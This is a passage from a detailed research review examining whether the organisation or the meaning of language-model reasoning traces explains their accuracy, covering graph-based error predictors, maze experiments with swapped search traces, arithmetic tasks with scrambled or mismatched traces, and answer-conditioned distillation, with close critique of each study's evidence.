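Part of this contrast comes from the way the method builds graphs. Before merging, all arrows run forward, so the first step can have only outgoing arrows and the last only incoming ones. A step late in a long trace also has more earlier steps to draw on, and wrong traces tend to be longer. Dividing the arrow counts by the number of steps helps, but the two numbers that compare incoming with outgoing arrows are not adjusted this way. The weights describe what the classifier uses, and Banfi and colleagues state that the weights do not show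 that an overloaded step causes the error.

Jiang and colleagues found that both too much and too little branching were associated with wrong answers. Their trees of wrong traces often had a single node with many explorations or checks, or many thoughts devoted to the same step. Others ran almost straight from an early step to a much deeper one, or skipped several steps. A selection method that always rewards more branching, or always rewards less, would miss some of these failures.

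### Redundant steps

Graphs may also help to distinguish useful from wasted steps. Banfi and colleagues trained another network to label individual steps, and it correctly identified about two-thirds of both the relevant and the redundant ones, though it found almost none of the false ones. They then divided the redundancy in a trace of L steps into two parts:

verification and exploration = (L − L_merged) / L

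path inefficiency = (L_merged − L_path) / L

L_merged is the number of steps left after merging repeats. L_path is the length of a shorter route that keeps only the steps GPT-5 Mini labels as relevant and is meant to place each one after the steps it depends on. For example, if a trace has 60 steps, merging leaves 56 and the route has 27, then verification and exploration account for 4 steps (6.7%) and path inefficiency for 29 (48.3%). The averages on GPQA were 6.6% and 49.0%. In the shortest third of the traces, the figures were 0% and 25.1%, compared with 19.2% and 72.6% in the longest third.

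Banfi and colleagues conclude that most redundancy is inefficiency rather than useful checking, but their calculation does not support such a firm conclusion. They say path inefficiency includes steps in a poor order. However, their algorithm visits every relevant step exactly once, deleting the weakest blocking arrow whenever the arrows block all the remaining steps. The order therefore cannot change the length of the route, and path inefficiency is in effect the share of steps that GPT-5 Mini labeled redundant or irrelevant after merging. GPT-5 Mini's instructions define a redundant step as one that repeats earlier information. A check that repeats a calculation could therefore count as inefficiency, so the 6.6% is not an estimate of how often the models check their work.

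The results for long traces are also hard to believe. For the 7B DeepSeek model, the two kinds of redundancy add up to 98.9% of the steps in the longest third of traces, which would leave about one necessary step in a hundred.

### Code and logic puzzles

Fang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Psychic*, also looked for structural signals, but in tasks where a program can check more of the work. They studied traces from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on three kinds of programming task: predicting a function's output, filling in missing code and translating code between languages. They also made harder tasks by feeding the output of one program into another. A language model arranged the segments of each trace into a "thought tree", attaching each segment to an earlier one as a continuation, a contrast or a rephrasing.

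Their classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It used the depth and branching of the thought tree, but also the kind of work done in each segment and features of the text, such as word count and variety of vocabulary. Its best accuracy was 89%, on traces in which QwQ-32B predicted the output of short Python functions.

The baseline for this figure is the accuracy of always predicting success. QwQ-32B solved 83% of those tasks, so the baseline would be about 83% if the test traces had the same mix of successes and failures. DeepSeek-R1 solved 94%, and the classifier's 88% accuracy was worse than always predicting success. The evidence is better for filling in code, where QwQ-32B solved 49% of the single-program tasks and the classifier was 79% accurate. On chains of three such programs, the classifier's accuracy fell to 71%, while always predicting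 failure would have been about 91% accurate.

When DeepSeek-R1 failed a task and its trace was unusual, Fang and colleagues also used the features to prompt the model to try again. It then solved 16 of 20 tasks with a single function, but only 10 of 66 with a chain of three. They selected traces already known to be wrong and did not compare the prompt with a plain second attempt, so the structural advice may not have contributed to the recoveries.

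Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, turned reasoning traces into graphs. The traces came from Tents, a puzzle where the player places tents beside trees on a grid. Each node is a single claim, such as "this cell contains a tent." Language models extract the claims and the arrows between them, and the puzzle program checks the claims it can against the rules and the solution.

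Berdoz and colleagues measure how concentrated the reasoning is. They imagine an equal amount of flow starting at every claim that has no premises. At each claim the flow divides equally among the outgoing arrows, until it reaches claims that lead nowhere. If p(v) is the share of all the flow that passes through claim v, the entropy is H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), and the efficiency of the trace is

η = (log |V| − H) / (log |V| − log |C*|)

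where |V| is the number of claims in the graph and |C*| is the smallest number that states the solution. Flow spread evenly over the whole graph gives an efficiency of 0. Flow spread evenly over just |C*| claims gives 1.

Across 85 solved puzzles, efficiency had almost no correlation with token count (−0.05) and a moderate one with the share of true claims (0.33). Efficiency could therefore distinguish focused traces from scattered ones that reached the same solution at similar length. Ten failed traces averaged 57% lower efficiency than 35 correct ones on puzzles of the same sizes, and their first errors came earlier.

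Ten failures on one type of puzzle are too few to establish a general pattern. The size of a trace was also more closely related to the truth of its claims than efficiency was, with a correlation of −0.67 for the number of claims. Berdoz and colleagues think that size mainly reflects the difficulty of the puzzle, and they value efficiency because it adjusts for size. Among traces of similar size, focus may therefore be a sign of good reasoning, but this is a narrower finding than showing that focus predicts which answers are right.

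### Content in the extracted graphs

Banfi and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both give their classifiers graphs without text, but language models made those graphs by reading the text. To label an arrow as inference, the labeller must judge whether one step follows from another, and a strength of 9 or 10 means it follows necessarily. If the last step of the manatee trace read 21 × 16 = 15, the labeller might detect the error and choose a different label or a lower strength. The error would then change the supposedly structural input, even though the correct dependency graph had not changed.

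LCoT2Tree is open to the same objection. It builds its sketch by prompting DeepSeek-V3 to find the correct version of each step, which should "have no errors in itself". A thought's position in the tree then depends on how it matches this corrected sketch. Each node also includes a running token count, so part of the method's success may come from length.

Banfi and colleagues ran controls on the 7B DeepSeek model that help to locate the source of their gain.

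| Input to the classifier | Accuracy on GPQA |
|---|---|
| Summary counts of steps and arrows | 60.5% |
| Length alone | 65.9% |
| Graph with arrow strengths but no labels | 66.1% |
| Averaged node and arrow features, with no passing of information along arrows | 68.4% |
| Full graph | 70.5% |
| Full graph without the inference label | 63.0% |
| Full graph plus a numerical encoding of each step's text | 64.8% |

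Without the labels, the graph was no better than length at telling good traces from bad ones. When the classifier could not follow the arrows between nodes, more than half of the full graph's advantage over length remained. The labels seem to matter more than the pattern of connections, although the results varied by several points depending on how the data was divided.

These controls do not prove that judgements of correctness leaked into the labels. A trace's mix of deductions and background is part of its organisation, even if someone must read the text to determine it. The network also failed to find false steps, which is evidence against a large leak. Researchers could measure any leak directly by replacing the numbers and facts with placeholders before labelling, or by corrupting a calculation and checking whether its arrows change.

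Adding the encoded text lowered accuracy, but this may not mean that content is useless for prediction. After setting aside traces for validation, the researchers had fewer than 400 for training, and a network can easily learn accidental patterns from long numerical encodings of so few examples. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) got a different result in a much larger comparison, *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, which used 347,496 traces from six models, covering medicine, finance, law, mathematics and general reasoning. They measured each predictor's AUC, which is how often it scores a right trace higher than a wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. Classifiers that read the text did best, at 67.2%. Graph methods did not reliably beat simpler methods that process the steps in sequence, even though the graph nodes contained the reasoning model's internal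 states, which gave these methods access to content.

The sequence of step types can still help predict whether a trace is correct, beyond what its length shows. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* sorts the text into six levels of thinking from a scheme used in education. On 9,132 mathematics traces, half of them correct, the share of each level and the transitions between levels improved predictions over length alone. The labels again come from a model's reading of the text.

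The prediction model in *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) had 43 inputs: the token count, the six shares and the 36 possible transitions.

### What the predictors respond to

A predictor that seems to judge reasoning may be responding to the final answer. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), using detectors that compare the text of ten responses to the same question to estimate whether the model is wrong. Their FORCE test replaces every final answer with the correct one, and their REMOVE test deletes the steps that state an answer. Both leave the rest of the reasoning intact, so a detector that judges the reasoning should still separate the originally correct responses from the incorrect ones.

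Many detectors failed. RACE, which compares reasoning paths as well as answers, had an AUC of 59% on GPQA responses from Gemma-3-27B after REMOVE, but 24% after FORCE, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A detector that only counts matching answers inevitably falls to 50% under FORCE, because all the answers then match.

Zollicoffer and colleagues also built a simple detector, TRACT, that ignores the announced answer. It uses signs such as question marks, increasing hedging, irregular step lengths and differences in vocabulary between responses. On GPQA, its AUC ranged from 57% to 79% across five models and both tests, but it fell to 45% for one model on an object-tracking task. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the features that compare vocabulary and repeated names reached 80% by themselves. On causal reasoning, hedging and step lengths were more useful. Wording and step lengths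 can therefore help predict errors without a dependency graph.

These tests did not include graph classifiers, and neither Banfi and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues report an equivalent test. Such a test would be worth running because a graph can also show how a trace ended. Banfi and colleagues stopped generation at about 16,000 tokens. A trace that reached this limit without an answer would produce a long graph with no concluding step, and a classifier could learn to label such traces wrong without detecting any flaw in the reasoning.

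## The case that a trace need not be valid or even about the problem

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University doubts an assumption behind the arguments so far, that the steps of a trace, or their organisation, do for the model roughly what they seem to do for a reader. The group accepts that writing a trace helps a model reach right answers, but not that the model must be following the argument a person sees in it. For example, a sentence that reads like a check may not function as one. If the group is right, neither structure nor content, as readers understand them, explains the improvement. Its main evidence comes from mazes, where a program can check every step.

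### Search traces for mazes

In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained models to find a path between two cells of a 30 × 30 grid, where each cell is either free or a wall. A plan counts as correct if every move is legal and the last one reaches the goal.

The training traces were records of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored from, and a closed list of cells it has finished with. Each cell n has a score

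f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. The algorithm repeatedly closes the open cell with the lowest score and adds its free neighbours to the open list, until it closes the goal.

Suppose the start is (2, 3) and the goal is (5, 7). The start has g = 0 and h = 3 + 4 = 7. Its right-hand neighbour (3, 3) scores 1 + 6 = 7 and its left-hand neighbour (1, 3) scores 1 + 8 = 9, so A* explores from the right-hand cell first. The trace records these operations as "close 2 3 c0 c7", "create 3 3 c1 c6" and "create 1 3 c1 c8". The plan comes after the trace.

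The models were small transformers with about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, trained from random weights with no earlier training on language or mazes. A program checks each trace by replaying it and keeping its own open and closed lists. It rejects the trace if, for example, a step opens a wall cell, closes a cell that is not on the open list, or closes one cell while another has a lower score.

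Stechly and colleagues then made a second training set by giving each maze the trace of a different maze. Each example now contained a maze, a search of an unrelated maze with its own start and goal, and the correct plan for the first maze.

### Swapped traces worked as well as valid ones

The main tests used mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm, which have no loops. In the 2026 revision of the study, a model trained only on solutions solved 10.0% of them. A model trained on valid traces solved 79.9%, and one trained on swapped traces solved 83.3%, even though none of the traces it generated passed the checker.

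The 2025 version also found a near-tie, with 50.1% for valid traces and 51.6% for swapped ones. But the model trained only on solutions reached 35.1%, so having any trace added about 15 points instead of about 70. The benefit evidently depends a good deal on the training set-up.

Swapped traces had a larger advantage when the training mazes came from another generator, which turns a random 30% to 50% of the cells into walls. Stechly and colleagues trained these models twice, starting from different random weights.

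| Test mazes | Valid traces, first run | Swapped traces, first run | Valid traces, second run | Swapped traces, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walls (as in training) | 56.2% | 89.1% | 64.9% | 86.8% |
| Caves with open chambers and loops | 62.1% | 95.4% | 66.3% | 87.8% |
| Wilson | 40.8% | 45.8% | 43.3% | 48.5% |
| Kruskal (no loops) | 44.6% | 51.0% | 44.3% | 54.9% |
| Depth-first (long corridors) | 19.9% | 29.0% | 20.6% | 30.7% |

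The swapped model did better on every type of maze in both runs, so chance is unlikely to explain its lead. Part of the lead may come from writing fewer malformed traces. Across the test mazes, 31% of the traces from the model trained on valid traces were malformed, compared with 4% for the swapped model. To write a valid search, a model must keep track of the given maze for thousands of tokens, and it can fail before it reaches the plan. A model trained on swapped traces has an easier task, because it can write a typical search that doesn't follow any particular maze.

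Stechly and colleagues took a model trained on Wilson mazes and tested it on 100 grids with the start and goal in open space. It solved only five. A* needs very little work on such a grid, but the model often wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. The researchers conclude that a long trace is a sign of an unfamiliar problem rather than a hard one.

### Right plans after invalid traces

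Even a model trained only on valid traces doesn't always write valid ones. In the 2025 version, 95.2% of such a model's correct plans for Wilson mazes came after a valid trace. For the caves, which were unlike its training mazes, the share was 4.0%, though the model solved only 2.5% of the caves.

Stechly and colleagues call the link between valid traces and correct plans loose. That seems too strong for familiar mazes, where 95.2% of correct plans had valid traces. The second run in the table above is harder to interpret. For Wilson mazes, they report that 42.6% of its correct plans had valid traces, compared with 89.0% in the first run. But the second run's validity figures are all just below its accuracy figures (43.3% for Wilson mazes), so they may be shares of all mazes, not of correct plans. If so, about 98% of its correct plans for Wilson mazes had valid traces.

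Stechly and colleagues applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct plans regardless of their traces. The model trained on valid traces of random-wall mazes became more accurate, but the share of its correct plans with valid traces fell from 89.0% to 52.1%. Across all its responses, the share of traces that closed a cell not on the open list rose from 18% to 40%. By contrast, the model trained on Wilson mazes produced a larger share of valid traces, up from 43% to 48%.

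### Why a mixture was worse

Stechly and colleagues also trained models on 50,000 Wilson mazes with only some of the traces swapped. Accuracy was high when all the traces were valid and when all were swapped, but it dipped in between. The model scored 64.7% with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three-quarters.

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) interpret the curve as a sign that training traces need "a consistent pattern" but do not need to be correct. Swapping a few traces breaks the pattern, while swapping all of them creates a new one.

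This reading fits the curve, but the dip is also evidence that the models used the content of valid traces. A swapped trace has the same format as a valid one and differs only in describing another maze. If a model made no use of the information in a trace about its maze, mixing the two kinds should do no harm. More plausibly, a model trained on valid traces learns to take the plan from the search, while a model trained on swapped traces learns to find the plan without it. A model trained on both has to learn two methods, with no reliable sign of which one to use for a given maze.

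The harm did not last through reinforcement learning, after which the three mixed models reached 82.5%, 87.9% and 91.2%. The model with the most swapped traces did best, though only 13.2% of its correct plans followed a valid trace.

### What survives in a swapped trace

A swapped trace is still a complete and valid search of some maze. Cells open before they close, the move counts are right, and the search ends at a goal. The swap keeps the dependencies between steps intact but destroys the connection between the trace and the problem.

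The maze result could therefore support the view that structure matters most. That view also fits the experiments of Li and colleagues, described earlier, in which student models did badly after training on traces whose steps came from other problems. Those traces were incoherent from one step to the next, whereas each swapped maze trace is coherent throughout. However, Stechly and colleagues cite one result that counts against this view. Dualformer, an earlier maze model, was trained on A* traces with steps removed, which breaks the search, and it beat a model trained on complete traces.

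Stechly and colleagues acknowledge that swapped traces also keep "some generic domain information". Every A* trace contains many examples of which cells are adjacent and how far apart two cells are. A model that starts from random weights has to learn these facts, and it can learn them as well from the wrong maze as from the right one. This could explain much of the gap between 10.0% and 83.3%, even if the trace the model writes at test time contributes nothing. A control with random coordinates in the A* format would help separate the two effects.

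The result may also depend on the task. In later experiments by the same group, Puduppully and colleagues found that models trained on swapped traces failed on long iGSM arithmetic problems.

### The same test on a pretrained model

If a model mainly learns basic facts about grids from swapped traces, the traces should help less when the model has already learned those facts. Stechly and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* traces written as English sentences.

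| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Solutions only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Valid traces | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

They consider this preliminary evidence that their findings extend to pretrained models, since training on swapped traces raised accuracy far above that of the untrained model. But training on solutions alone raised it just as far. Compared with that baseline, swapped traces made no real difference on four types of maze and lowered accuracy by 23 points on the caves, while valid traces raised it by 21 points on the depth-first mazes. On all three types without loops, every correct plan followed a valid trace.

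In this model, valid traces sometimes helped, but swapped ones did not. Stechly and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included maze problems, so the model needed to learn only the answer format. That would explain the high scores for solutions alone, but it would also make the test weak evidence about why traces help when a model needs them.

### Wrong traces in question answering

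Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, looked for the same separation in questions about short texts. Their traces have two parts, the type of question and the facts needed to answer it. In one example, the text lists a man's employers with dates, and the question asks where else he worked while at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. A correct trace classifies the relation as "during" and cites his job at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect trace gives another relation and an irrelevant job, but both kinds of training example end with the right answer.

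They trained students on three datasets: CoTemp QA, with questions about overlapping periods like this one; MARCO, with real search queries; and bAbI, with simple reasoning puzzles.

| Dataset | Student | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
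| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Incorrect traces beat correct ones in three of the seven comparisons and lost in four, including the one with the largest student. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that correct traces do not reliably improve answers, which the table supports. They also suggest that students learn the structural pattern of the traces and ignore their meaning. The evidence for this is weaker, because only one student, Qwen on MARCO, did much better with traces than without, and an experiment can't show which part of a trace helps when the traces don't help.

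On MARCO, students trained to cite the wrong passage scored higher at citing the right one than students trained to cite the right one (52.5% against 40.6% for Qwen), so either the measure or the set of incorrect traces may be flawed. For students trained on incorrect traces, a statistical test found no significant association between right traces and right answers. Bhambri and colleagues take this as proof that the two are independent, but failing to find an association does not prove that none exists.

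In the same study, 100 people rated traces, 25 for each of four types. On a five-point scale, the short correct traces scored 4.86 for helping readers understand the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's long traces scored 3.31. Yet training on R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for most of the student models. The traces that help a model learn can evidently differ from those that people find easy to follow, though these two types differ greatly in length as well as clarity.

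### Dots in place of steps

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) tested the idea that meaningless text can help before the maze study did. It replaced the steps of a trace with filler tokens, such as dots. On 3SUM, the task of finding three numbers with a given sum, models trained this way did almost as well as models trained to write out steps.

Dots can help because a transformer computes at every position, whatever the token, and later positions can use the results. But the dots are the same for every problem, so the model never feeds an intermediate result back in as text, and all the extra computation runs in parallel. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* places the limit at TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve, even when the number of dots grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Written steps can take a transformer beyond that class. Filler can therefore replace a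 trace when the work divides into independent parts, such as testing many triples of numbers, but there is no reason to expect this when each step depends on the one before.

Filler improves current models' accuracy, though usually not by much. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 50 dots raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy at adding two recalled facts from 21.1% to 24.1%, and 50 counting tokens raised a Kimi model's from 27.3% to 35.6%. The largest gain quoted in the paper was on systems of equations, where Kimi K2.5 went from 28.7% to 45.8% when it wrote 25 counting tokens itself. Filler placed before the question did not help, which is consistent with the benefit coming from extra computation on the question.

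Stechly and colleagues have a different explanation for the benefit of meaningless traces. They suggest that a trace acts as an addition to the prompt that makes a right answer more likely. For a task T and an addition PA, they write

P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T))

where Sol(y, T) means that y solves T. Training would then teach the model to produce a useful addition for each task, and the addition need not make sense to anyone. As evidence that senseless text can have large effects, they point to the meaningless strings that attackers use to get past a model's safeguards.

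The proposal is speculative, as its proponents admit, and swapped traces fit it poorly. The swap is random, so nothing in training rewards the model for fitting the trace to the maze. If the trace still helps, roughly the same added text must work for every maze, which makes it more like a row of dots than a prompt chosen for the task.

When models have learned to write their own traces through reinforcement learning, their answers seem to depend on the content of those traces. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) compared the probability of a model's answer after its own trace with the probability after a trace of similar length for another question. If only the amount of text mattered, the two would be about equal. For every model tested, the answer was less likely on average after the other trace. Success with swapped traces in training therefore does not carry over to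 swapping the traces of a finished model. This doesn't prove that the original traces were valid, because a trace that supports a different answer could itself make the original answer less likely.

### The argument against calling it reasoning

In *Position* (ICML 2026), Kambhampati and colleagues ask researchers to stop describing traces as reasoning or thinking. When DeepSeek-R1 writes "aha", they argue, a reader imagines a sudden change of mind, but the word only adds one more token to the context for the model's next step. They object for the same reason to Gandhi and colleagues describing checking and backtracking as cognitive behaviours. They do not object to studies of how traces help the model itself, such as Bogdan and colleagues' work.

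Their claim is more limited than the title suggests. They say that traces can mean something to readers but don't have to, and that any such meaning may be imitation of human writing in the training data. They therefore advise checking the solution rather than relying on a plausible trace. In another of their studies, showing people traces or summaries made them more likely to accept wrong answers.

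This advice holds even if most traces are meaningful, since a reader can't tell which ones are. There is less evidence for the broader claim that the meaning of the steps does not explain why traces work. The best evidence comes from small models on a single kind of puzzle, and the group's own tests on pretrained models gave mixed results.

In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati said that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", something between matching patterns and reasoning, and that their traces are like mumbling to jog one's memory. He does not dispute the results, and called OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, a sign of "wondrous times". Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the model that produced the proof reasons as a human would, and he dismissed a set of sceptical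 papers from 2025 as unscientific. He objected specifically to work from Apple, which he said had tested models with a training quirk that newer ones lack. OpenAI has published only a rewritten summary of the model's trace for the proof, so outside researchers can't check whether the original trace was a valid derivation.

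## The case that the content of the steps matters

Student models could learn well from wrong traces even if content matters. A model that tolerates errors in its training data may still be misled by errors in a trace it is relying on. If so, content should matter most on problems that a model can't solve without writing down intermediate results.

### Longer arithmetic problems

Puduppully and colleagues trained three models with 124 million parameters each from scratch on iGSM problems of up to 15 operations. The models differed only in what came between the problem and the answer. The first trained on valid traces, the second on swapped traces (each taken from an unrelated problem), and the third on answers with no trace. Each test used 4,096 problems.

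| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The most common answer in iGSM is 0, because a product is 0 whenever one of its factors is 0. A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%, and at 20 operations the models without valid traces did barely better than that.

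The swapped model's 81.7% comes mostly from easy problems. Nearly half of the test problems behind that figure need four operations or fewer, and the model solved almost all of those. It solved 82% of problems with seven operations and 30% of those with eleven. In one easy problem, a bass has 11 of one kind of bone, a shark has the same number of another kind, and the model has to find how many the shark has. The model wrote a trace about canned peas and canned broth, in which every quantity was 0, and then answered 11. Puduppully and colleagues call such a trace "pure ritual". The model must have found the answer from the problem alone.

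From five operations upwards, the model with no traces did slightly better than the swapped model at every length tested, even though a swapped trace is orderly and its steps follow from one another. Matching each swapped trace to the number of operations in the real problem didn't help (16.1% at 20 operations). A defender of structure could reply that a swapped trace has the wrong dependencies for the problem as well as the wrong numbers. The result still rules out the idea that any coherent derivation is enough.

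Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model on traces whose statements were all true but whose steps were poorly chosen. These traces computed every quantity in the problem, including irrelevant ones like the walruses in the salt-marsh example, in a random order that respected the dependencies. The model scored 86.5% at 15 operations, 75.3% at 20 and 68.7% at 23. It trailed the model trained on minimal traces at 15 and 20 operations and beat it at 23, though two runs of the minimal recipe differed by ten points there. Traces with unnecessary steps did far less harm than traces that worked on the wrong problem.

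### Traces with a scrambled opening

In another set of experiments, Puduppully and colleagues shuffled together the tokens from the opening sentences of each training trace into a single block and left the remaining sentences intact. With 30% shuffling, the first two sentences of the salt-marsh trace, which give the number of ilea and the number of manatees, would become a jumble of words, letters and digits.

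| Sentences shuffled | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| 50% | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| 75% | 83.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 100% | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |

These models learned to write a scrambled block of their own, followed by normal steps, so none of their traces were valid. Even so, shuffling 10% of the sentences did not lower accuracy. One reason may be that solutions have to begin with quantities stated in the problem, and these are the easiest to do without. With 30% shuffled, accuracy at 20 operations fell by about half, to 43.5%, still far above the 18.0% of the model with no trace. A second training run gave 38.1%. The scores in the last two rows are near zero for a different reason, which is that those models mostly failed to stop writing and give an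 answer on long problems.

In two examples, the model's answer depended on a number in a scrambled block, although the block had no grammar or readable order. In a problem about supermarkets, the first readable step after the block was T = B = 13. No sentence had defined B, but 13 was the value the step needed, and the model reached the correct answer. In a similar problem, the first readable step took 5 from the block where it needed 19. All the later arithmetic was right, but the model answered 19 instead of 10.

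Puduppully and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a trace matters for generalisation, since models did well on longer problems only when their traces contained results for the problem being solved. This narrows the earlier claim by Kambhampati's group that training traces need only a consistent pattern. Puduppully and colleagues also conclude that a useful trace need not be a valid derivation. The 30% model never wrote a valid derivation, and even the model trained on valid traces sometimes reached right answers through invalid ones.

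### Why the mazes gave a different result

In the maze experiments of Stechly and colleagues, swapped traces worked about as well as valid ones, even on new types of maze. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that these mazes differ from harder iGSM problems. A new type of maze changes the layout but not the size of the grid, whereas a harder iGSM problem needs a longer chain of computations. A trace about another problem, like a row of dots, can't record the intermediate results that such a chain needs.

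The form of the answer may matter too. The answer to a maze is a path that the model writes one move at a time, so it can use earlier moves to work out the next, whereas an iGSM answer is a single number. Asking the maze models only for the length of the path would test this explanation.

The models may also have differed in what they could learn from their traces. The maze models may have learned basic facts about grids from swapped traces. The iGSM models trained on new problems throughout, about 51 million in all (512 per step for 100,000 steps). They apparently learned the basic arithmetic from the problems and answers alone, so they had nothing more to learn from swapped traces.

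### Traces written towards a known answer

When a teacher model can't solve a problem, developers sometimes show it the correct answer and ask for a trace that arrives there. These traces pass the usual filter because their final answers are correct. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind *ReasoningFlow*) tested whether traces written with the answer shown are as good as those written without it. The researchers had Qwen3-8B write traces for the same 935 mathematics problems under both conditions, kept only traces with correct answers, and trained a copy of the model on each set.

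Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH500 before this training. It scored 95.1% after training on traces written with the answer hidden and 78.9% after training on traces written with the answer shown, a loss of 16.2 points averaged over three runs. The loss was 4.9 points on grade-school problems and 27.2 on AIME problems. In code, where the model saw a reference solution and every trace ended in a program that passed its tests, the loss was about nine points. Two multiple-choice tests showed no clear loss.

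| Traces used for training | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Answer hidden | 95.1% |
| Answer hidden, traces cut to the length of the others | 95.0% |
| Answer shown, with a request to reach it | 78.9% |
| Answer shown, with an instruction to derive it first | 90.7% |
| Answer shown, only traces that state it early | 64.2% |
| The same traces without the line that first states it | 88.8% |
| Answer shown, only traces that do not state it early | 86.2% |

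A trace counts as stating the answer early if the answer appears in the first fifth of the text. This was true of 47.4% of the traces written with the answer shown and 26.6% of those written with it hidden. The student trained on early-answer traces scored 29.8 points lower than when trained on answer-hidden traces for the same problems. Deleting one line from each early-answer trace, typically 1.4% of its text, recovered 24.6 of those points. By comparison, overwriting 70% of the digits lowered the score of Li and colleagues' student by only about four points, although randomising every digit made its score collapse.

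Stating the answer early seems at first to be a fault of structure, because the statement is true and every trace has to make it eventually, so only its position is wrong. For example, a trace for the salt-marsh problem could open with "The marsh has 14 organs" and continue with five correct steps.

However, the position of the answer can't be the whole explanation. For the problems behind the early-answer traces, the model also stated the answer early in 48.9% of the traces it wrote without being shown the answer. The student trained on those traces scored 94.0%. In them, the model had presumably worked out the answer before stating it and used the rest of the trace to check it, whereas the harmful traces state an answer that no earlier step supports.

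A missing dependency is a structural fault by the definition used here, but finding one requires reading the steps to see whether they lead to the answer. The sequence of step types could be the same whether the model derived its answer or copied it from the prompt. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to content, but they contrast content with length and did not try to separate it from structure. Moving the line to the end of the trace instead of deleting it would test the effect of order more directly.

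The damage probably occurs when the student faces a new problem. It has learned to state an answer early, but it hasn't been given one, so it has to guess. Training on traces that contain no errors can thus lead a student to write false statements. In 62 of its wrong traces on MATH500, the student gave its eventual answer in the first fifth of the text 74.2% of the time, compared with 44.7% in its correct traces. It also failed to reach any answer on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the student trained on answer-hidden traces.

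Lee and colleagues trained eight models, each on its own traces, and the loss ranged from 1.2 points for a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to 29.8 for Qwen3-1.7B. Six of the eight figures come from single training runs. The loss was larger for models more inclined to state the answer early when they could see it.

### Errors that reinforcement learning repairs

Training on incorrect steps can lower a model's accuracy. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K solutions into which a program had inserted errors. The program changed a number, an operation or a result in one equation and usually carried the error through to the end. A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was right. On average, accuracy fell from 43.6% with correct solutions to 13.8% when every solution was corrupt.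 Errors in the first equation did more harm than errors in the last.

This is a much larger loss than Li and colleagues or Yu and colleagues found with wrong traces. The student was smaller and solved only 22% of the problems on its first attempt before any training, so it had less knowledge to draw on. The average also exaggerates the effect of wrong steps, because two of the three versions of the data had wrong final answers, which teach the student to give wrong answers. The most harmful version combined correct steps with a wrong answer.

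Misra and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning, and accuracy rose to about 60% no matter how corrupt the examples had been. A model that started from eight tiny examples of false addition, such as 655 + 115 = 26, reached 69.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 60.7% for one that started from full, correct GSM8K solutions and 35.0% for one that started without any examples. They infer that the examples teach the form of a trace and that the model then finds the reasoning during reinforcement learning.

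This is good evidence that, for one small model and easy problems, the content of the first examples can be wrong without lasting harm. It is compatible with the claim that content matters in the traces a model uses to solve problems. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers, so if the model needs correct intermediate results to reach those answers, training will favour traces that contain such results. Misra and colleagues scored only final answers, so they did not establish whether the repaired model's steps were correct.

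### A wrong number at the start of a trace

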